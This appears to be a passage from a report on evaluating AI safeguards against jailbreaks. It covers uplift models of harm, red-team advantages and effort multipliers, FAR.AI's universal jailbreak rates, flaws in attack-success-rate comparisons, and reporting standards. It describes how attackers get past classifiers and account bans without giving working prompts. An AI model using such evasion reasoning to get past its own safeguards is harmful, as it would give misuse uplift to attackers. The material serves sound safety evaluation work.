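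### From testing time to risk

Many tests end with a jailbreak after some number of hours, and the developer has to decide whether that is long enough. Clymer and colleagues use an uplift model, which estimates how much harm an assistant adds to what people could do without it.

Experts estimate how many people attempt a certain kind of attack each year (a), how much damage a successful attempt does (D), and how long people keep trying before they give up. They also estimate p(t), the chance that an attempt lasting t days succeeds. The expected harm per year is a × D × ∫ p(t)f(t)dt, where f(t) describes how common attempts of each length are. The integral is the share of all attempts that succeed.

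The developer calculates this harm once for a world with the safeguarded assistant and once for a world with no assistant, then subtracts the second figure from the first. (The paper's formula for the second figure appears to contain a misprint. It uses the success curve for an assistant without safeguards, which would make the added harm negative whenever the safeguards slowed anyone down. By the paper's own definitions, it should use the curve for no assistant.)

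In the model, safeguards delay the attacker. An attacker who gets Q answers a day from an unprotected assistant needs r/Q days to get r answers. With safeguards, the attacker needs r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time needed to evade the safeguards for those r answers. An attacker who gets all r answers has the same chance of success as without safeguards, but many attackers will have given up by then.

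Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and can use 10 a day, so an unprotected assistant would provide them in 10 days. For simplicity, suppose that attackers have no chance of success until they have all 100 answers and a 10% chance afterwards, and that nobody succeeds without the assistant.

The developer measures the delay twice. An ordinary tester spends 10 days searching for jailbreaks and would have lost six accounts to bans. Replacing each account takes an estimated five days, so the bans add 30 days, for a total of 40. An advantaged tester, who can see classifier scores, searches for three days and would have lost one account, for a total of eight days.

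| Measure of the delay | Days of delay | Days to get all the answers | Share of attempts that last this long | Share of attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0 | 10 | 100% | 10% |
| Ordinary tester | 40 | 50 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Advantaged tester | 8 | 18 | 30% | 3% |

The first row has 100% because Clymer and colleagues count only attempts that last more than two weeks. The other shares are invented.

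If the developer's limit is a 1% success rate, the safeguards pass by the ordinary tester's measure and fail by the advantaged tester's. With 20 attempts a year and $1 billion of damage per success, a 1% success rate means $200 million of expected damage a year. The expected damage is $100 million a year using the ordinary tester's estimate and $600 million using the advantaged tester's.

The ordinary tester's result also depends heavily on the estimated delay from bans, which accounts for 30 of the 40 days. If an attacker could replace an account in one day instead of five, the total delay would fall to 16 days, and the attacker would need 26 days in all. If the share of attempts still going declines smoothly between 18 and 50 days, about 19% of attempts would last that long. The estimated success rate would then be 1.9%, and the safeguards would fail by both measures.

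Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, but they think developers can make all of them conservative. One false assumption is that attempts are independent, which stops being true once somebody posts a jailbreak that everyone can use. To study that case, they simulate the sudden release of a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless.

With the example settings, the risk takes three months to rise above the limit because attackers still have to do the rest of the work. A developer that promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month would therefore have enough time. A month would be far too long for an attack that takes only a few days.

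A developer might be able to justify launching a model even though advantaged testers have found a jailbreak, if the threat develops slowly and the developer would notice attackers using the jailbreak quickly enough to respond. It would need evidence that it would notice that quickly.

### When the size of the advantage is known

A developer that knows the effort multiplier can convert the advantaged tester's time into an attacker's time. If the multiplier is 5, the tester's 8 days become 40 attacker days, and the estimate falls from 3% back to 0.5%. The advantage then shortens the test without making the estimate less accurate.

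The multiplier has to account for everything the advantage changed. In the example, the ordinary tester searched only about 3.3 times as long as the advantaged one but would have lost six times as many accounts. If the developer measured the multiplier in working hours alone, it would convert the 8 days to about 27 days and underestimate how much the safeguards slow an attacker.

If nobody has measured the multiplier, the test gives the developer only an upper bound on real attackers' success rate. Attackers should need at least as long as a red team with more help, so at most 3% of their attempts succeed, but the true figure could be 2.9% or 0.5%. This doesn't establish whether the system meets the 1% limit. If the bound had been 0.8%, the developer could have claimed to meet the limit even with the multiplier unmeasured.

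A rough estimate of the multiplier is sometimes enough. To get down to 1%, the safeguards must delay attackers long enough that only 10% of attempts last to the end. If the shares decline smoothly, this happens at about 38 days, of which 28 are delay. The developer therefore only has to show that the multiplier is at least 28/8, or 3.5.

A developer could run the matched-team experiment described earlier with 32 skilled testers and still not know whether its safeguards meet the limit. Sixteen successes in each group give a range from half the estimated multiplier to twice the estimate. If the estimate is 5, the true value could be as low as 2.5. The 8 days would then become only 20, about 15% of attempts would last the necessary 30 days, and 1.5% would succeed.

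FAR.AI's results measure one advantage, a tester's experience. For Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those the experienced tester chose, about 12 times the share. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%, a factor of about 26. The experienced tester had no inside information, so these figures don't show how much access to internal documents or classifier scores would help.

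Across the ten combinations of model and subject area, those with high success rates for random attacks also had high rates for chosen ones (a rank correlation of 0.93). This supports the idea of converting one tester's results into another's, since the experienced tester was mostly better at exploiting the same weaknesses. But a developer that applied Grok's conversion factor to Gemini would be wrong by half. No factor can be calculated for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because neither kind of attack succeeded against them.

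### False alarms and excuses

Cautious developers may choose the pessimistic option at every step. They might use an advantaged tester's time, tell testers the right answers, let them start with the easiest requests, assume account bans hardly slow anyone down, and take the highest expert estimate of the number of attackers. If each choice doubles the estimated risk, the result is 32 times too high.

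Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening AI companies unnecessarily. They think researchers still need to work out how to make evaluations reliable without making them so pessimistic. Until then, a developer could calculate its best guess alongside the cautious estimate. If the best guess is 0.1% and the cautious estimate is 3.2%, people can see how much of the higher figure comes from caution.

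Developers can also make the opposite mistake and explain away every failed test. When advantaged testers find a jailbreak, the developer can say, perhaps correctly, that real attackers wouldn't have had the documents, the scores or the exemption from bans. But if the developer would launch whether or not the safeguards held, the test has no influence on the decision.

A developer that discounts a jailbreak because the red team had advantages real attackers lack should name the advantage the jailbreak needed. The developer can often check this, starting by trying the jailbreak from an ordinary account with every safeguard on. If the jailbreak fails there, the developer has a good reason to discount it. If it works, the developer has to argue that attackers wouldn't find it, perhaps because the search required thousands of flagged requests or continuous access to scores. That argument is much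 weaker if the testers got the idea from a document that could leak.

If a developer attributes a red team's success to the advantages it was given, the developer shouldn't be the only one to judge that explanation. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues recommend that whoever reviews a safety case also review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. The person writing the risk case could look for ways an attacker might succeed without each of those advantages.

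### When success rates are comparable

Developers often want to compare two tests, for example to show that this year's safeguards are better than last year's or that informed testers do better than uninformed ones. They usually compare attack success rates, the share of attacks or harmful requests for which testers got what they wanted. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many such comparisons are meaningless because the two rates measure different things or because the measurements are poor.

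One study reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one, but it gave the new attack 392 tries at each request and the older one a single try. With 392 independent tries, an attack that has a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once. The study therefore couldn't show that the new attack was better.

The number of tries can matter more than the skill of the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent an older open model a set of supposedly harmful requests 50 times each, without a jailbreak, and got at least one successful answer for 83% of the requests. A large earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks reported 88% for the best of them on the same model, though with a slightly different grader.

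Some of the supposedly harmful requests were harmless, such as a question about how to use dating apps successfully. A system that answers it hasn't failed a safety test, so including such questions makes the attack success rate too high.

Graders also make mistakes. If a grader recognises a share s of real successes and wrongly counts a share w of failures as successes, an attack with a true success rate of x gets a measured rate of sx + w(1 − x). Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50%. A grader that is right 80% of the time on both can give measured rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because the mix of missed successes and failures counted as successes differs between them.

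When attacks rarely succeed, most of the successes that even a good grader reports can be false. When checked against human judgement, FAR.AI's automated graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. At that rate, 1,000 failed attacks would produce about 23 apparent successes, so a person needs to review them before anyone announces a jailbreak.

The same graders missed about 24% of real successes. If they missed that share for every attack, one that always worked would have a measured success rate of 76%, barely above the 75% that FAR.AI requires for a universal jailbreak. In biology, where they missed a third, the same attack would measure 67% and not count. The graders can't be that inaccurate for every attack, because Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology. Still, FAR.AI may have missed some jailbreaks that worked on most requests, including for the two models in which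 it found no universal jailbreaks.

Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply these criticisms to red teams that only want to show that a weakness exists. One jailbreak that a person has checked is enough for that, whatever the success rate. A developer that cites a low success rate as evidence of safety has to be much more careful about how it measured that rate.

### What a report should state

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026), from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report in a standard form how easily people can get past the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do. It also recommends that developers publish how often the safeguards block harmless requests.

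GovAI wants developers to judge safeguards separately for each major deployment configuration, because companies may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers. It also wants developers to explain how they reassess the safeguards after new findings. GovAI sketches a system of "safeguard levels" for judging whether a deployment is adequately protected against different kinds of attackers. These levels would make it harder for a developer to test against a lone novice and let readers assume that the result covers a well-funded group.

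*STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a precedent for this kind of standard. It proposed a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemistry and biology, and drew on consultation with 23 experts.

For a safeguard test, readers also need to know how much help the testers had. A useful report would state:

- **Access:** what each tester could see, such as documents, verdicts or classifier scores, when they got it, and whether they were exempt from bans.
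- **Configuration:** which version of the model and safeguards they attacked, which thresholds or layers the developer had changed, and how the launched version differs.
- **Hours:** how long each tester worked, including those who found nothing, how many requests they sent, how much computing they used, and how much time the developer added for bans.
- **Skill:** what the testers had broken before, and ideally how long they took to break another system that readers can use for comparison.
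- **Incentives:** how the developer paid them, whether they owned shares, and whether the developer could stop them from publishing.
- **Pass rule:** what counted as a success, how many tries each request got, how often the graders were wrong, and which result would have delayed the launch.

A developer might share the details of its thresholds only with reviewers, because those details could help attackers. That risk doesn't justify hiding how many hours the red team worked, what incentives it had or what counted as a pass.

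The developer should write down the pass rule before testing begins, because once the results are in, everybody knows which rule would give the answer they want. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that setting limits for test results makes it possible to decide openly whether to launch. Without agreed limits, people have to decide under pressure. When Anthropic released Claude Fable to the public, some people feared users could get around its safeguards, and according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, government officials improvised a response.

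A pass rule should also say how much the developer may adjust for testers' advantages. In the example with the 1% limit, the developer could promise to launch if the estimate is under the limit using the advantaged tester's unadjusted time. If it isn't, the developer could multiply that time by 2.5, the lowest plausible multiplier from an earlier experiment. If the estimate is still too high, the developer would repair the safeguards and test again.

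Under this rule, the estimate would be 1.5% and the developer would have to postpone the launch, even though its best guess was 0.5%. It could reduce the chance of such a delay by measuring the multiplier more precisely before the test. The experiment would need about 60 successes in each group of testers, instead of 16, to rule out a multiplier below 3.5 when the estimate is 5.
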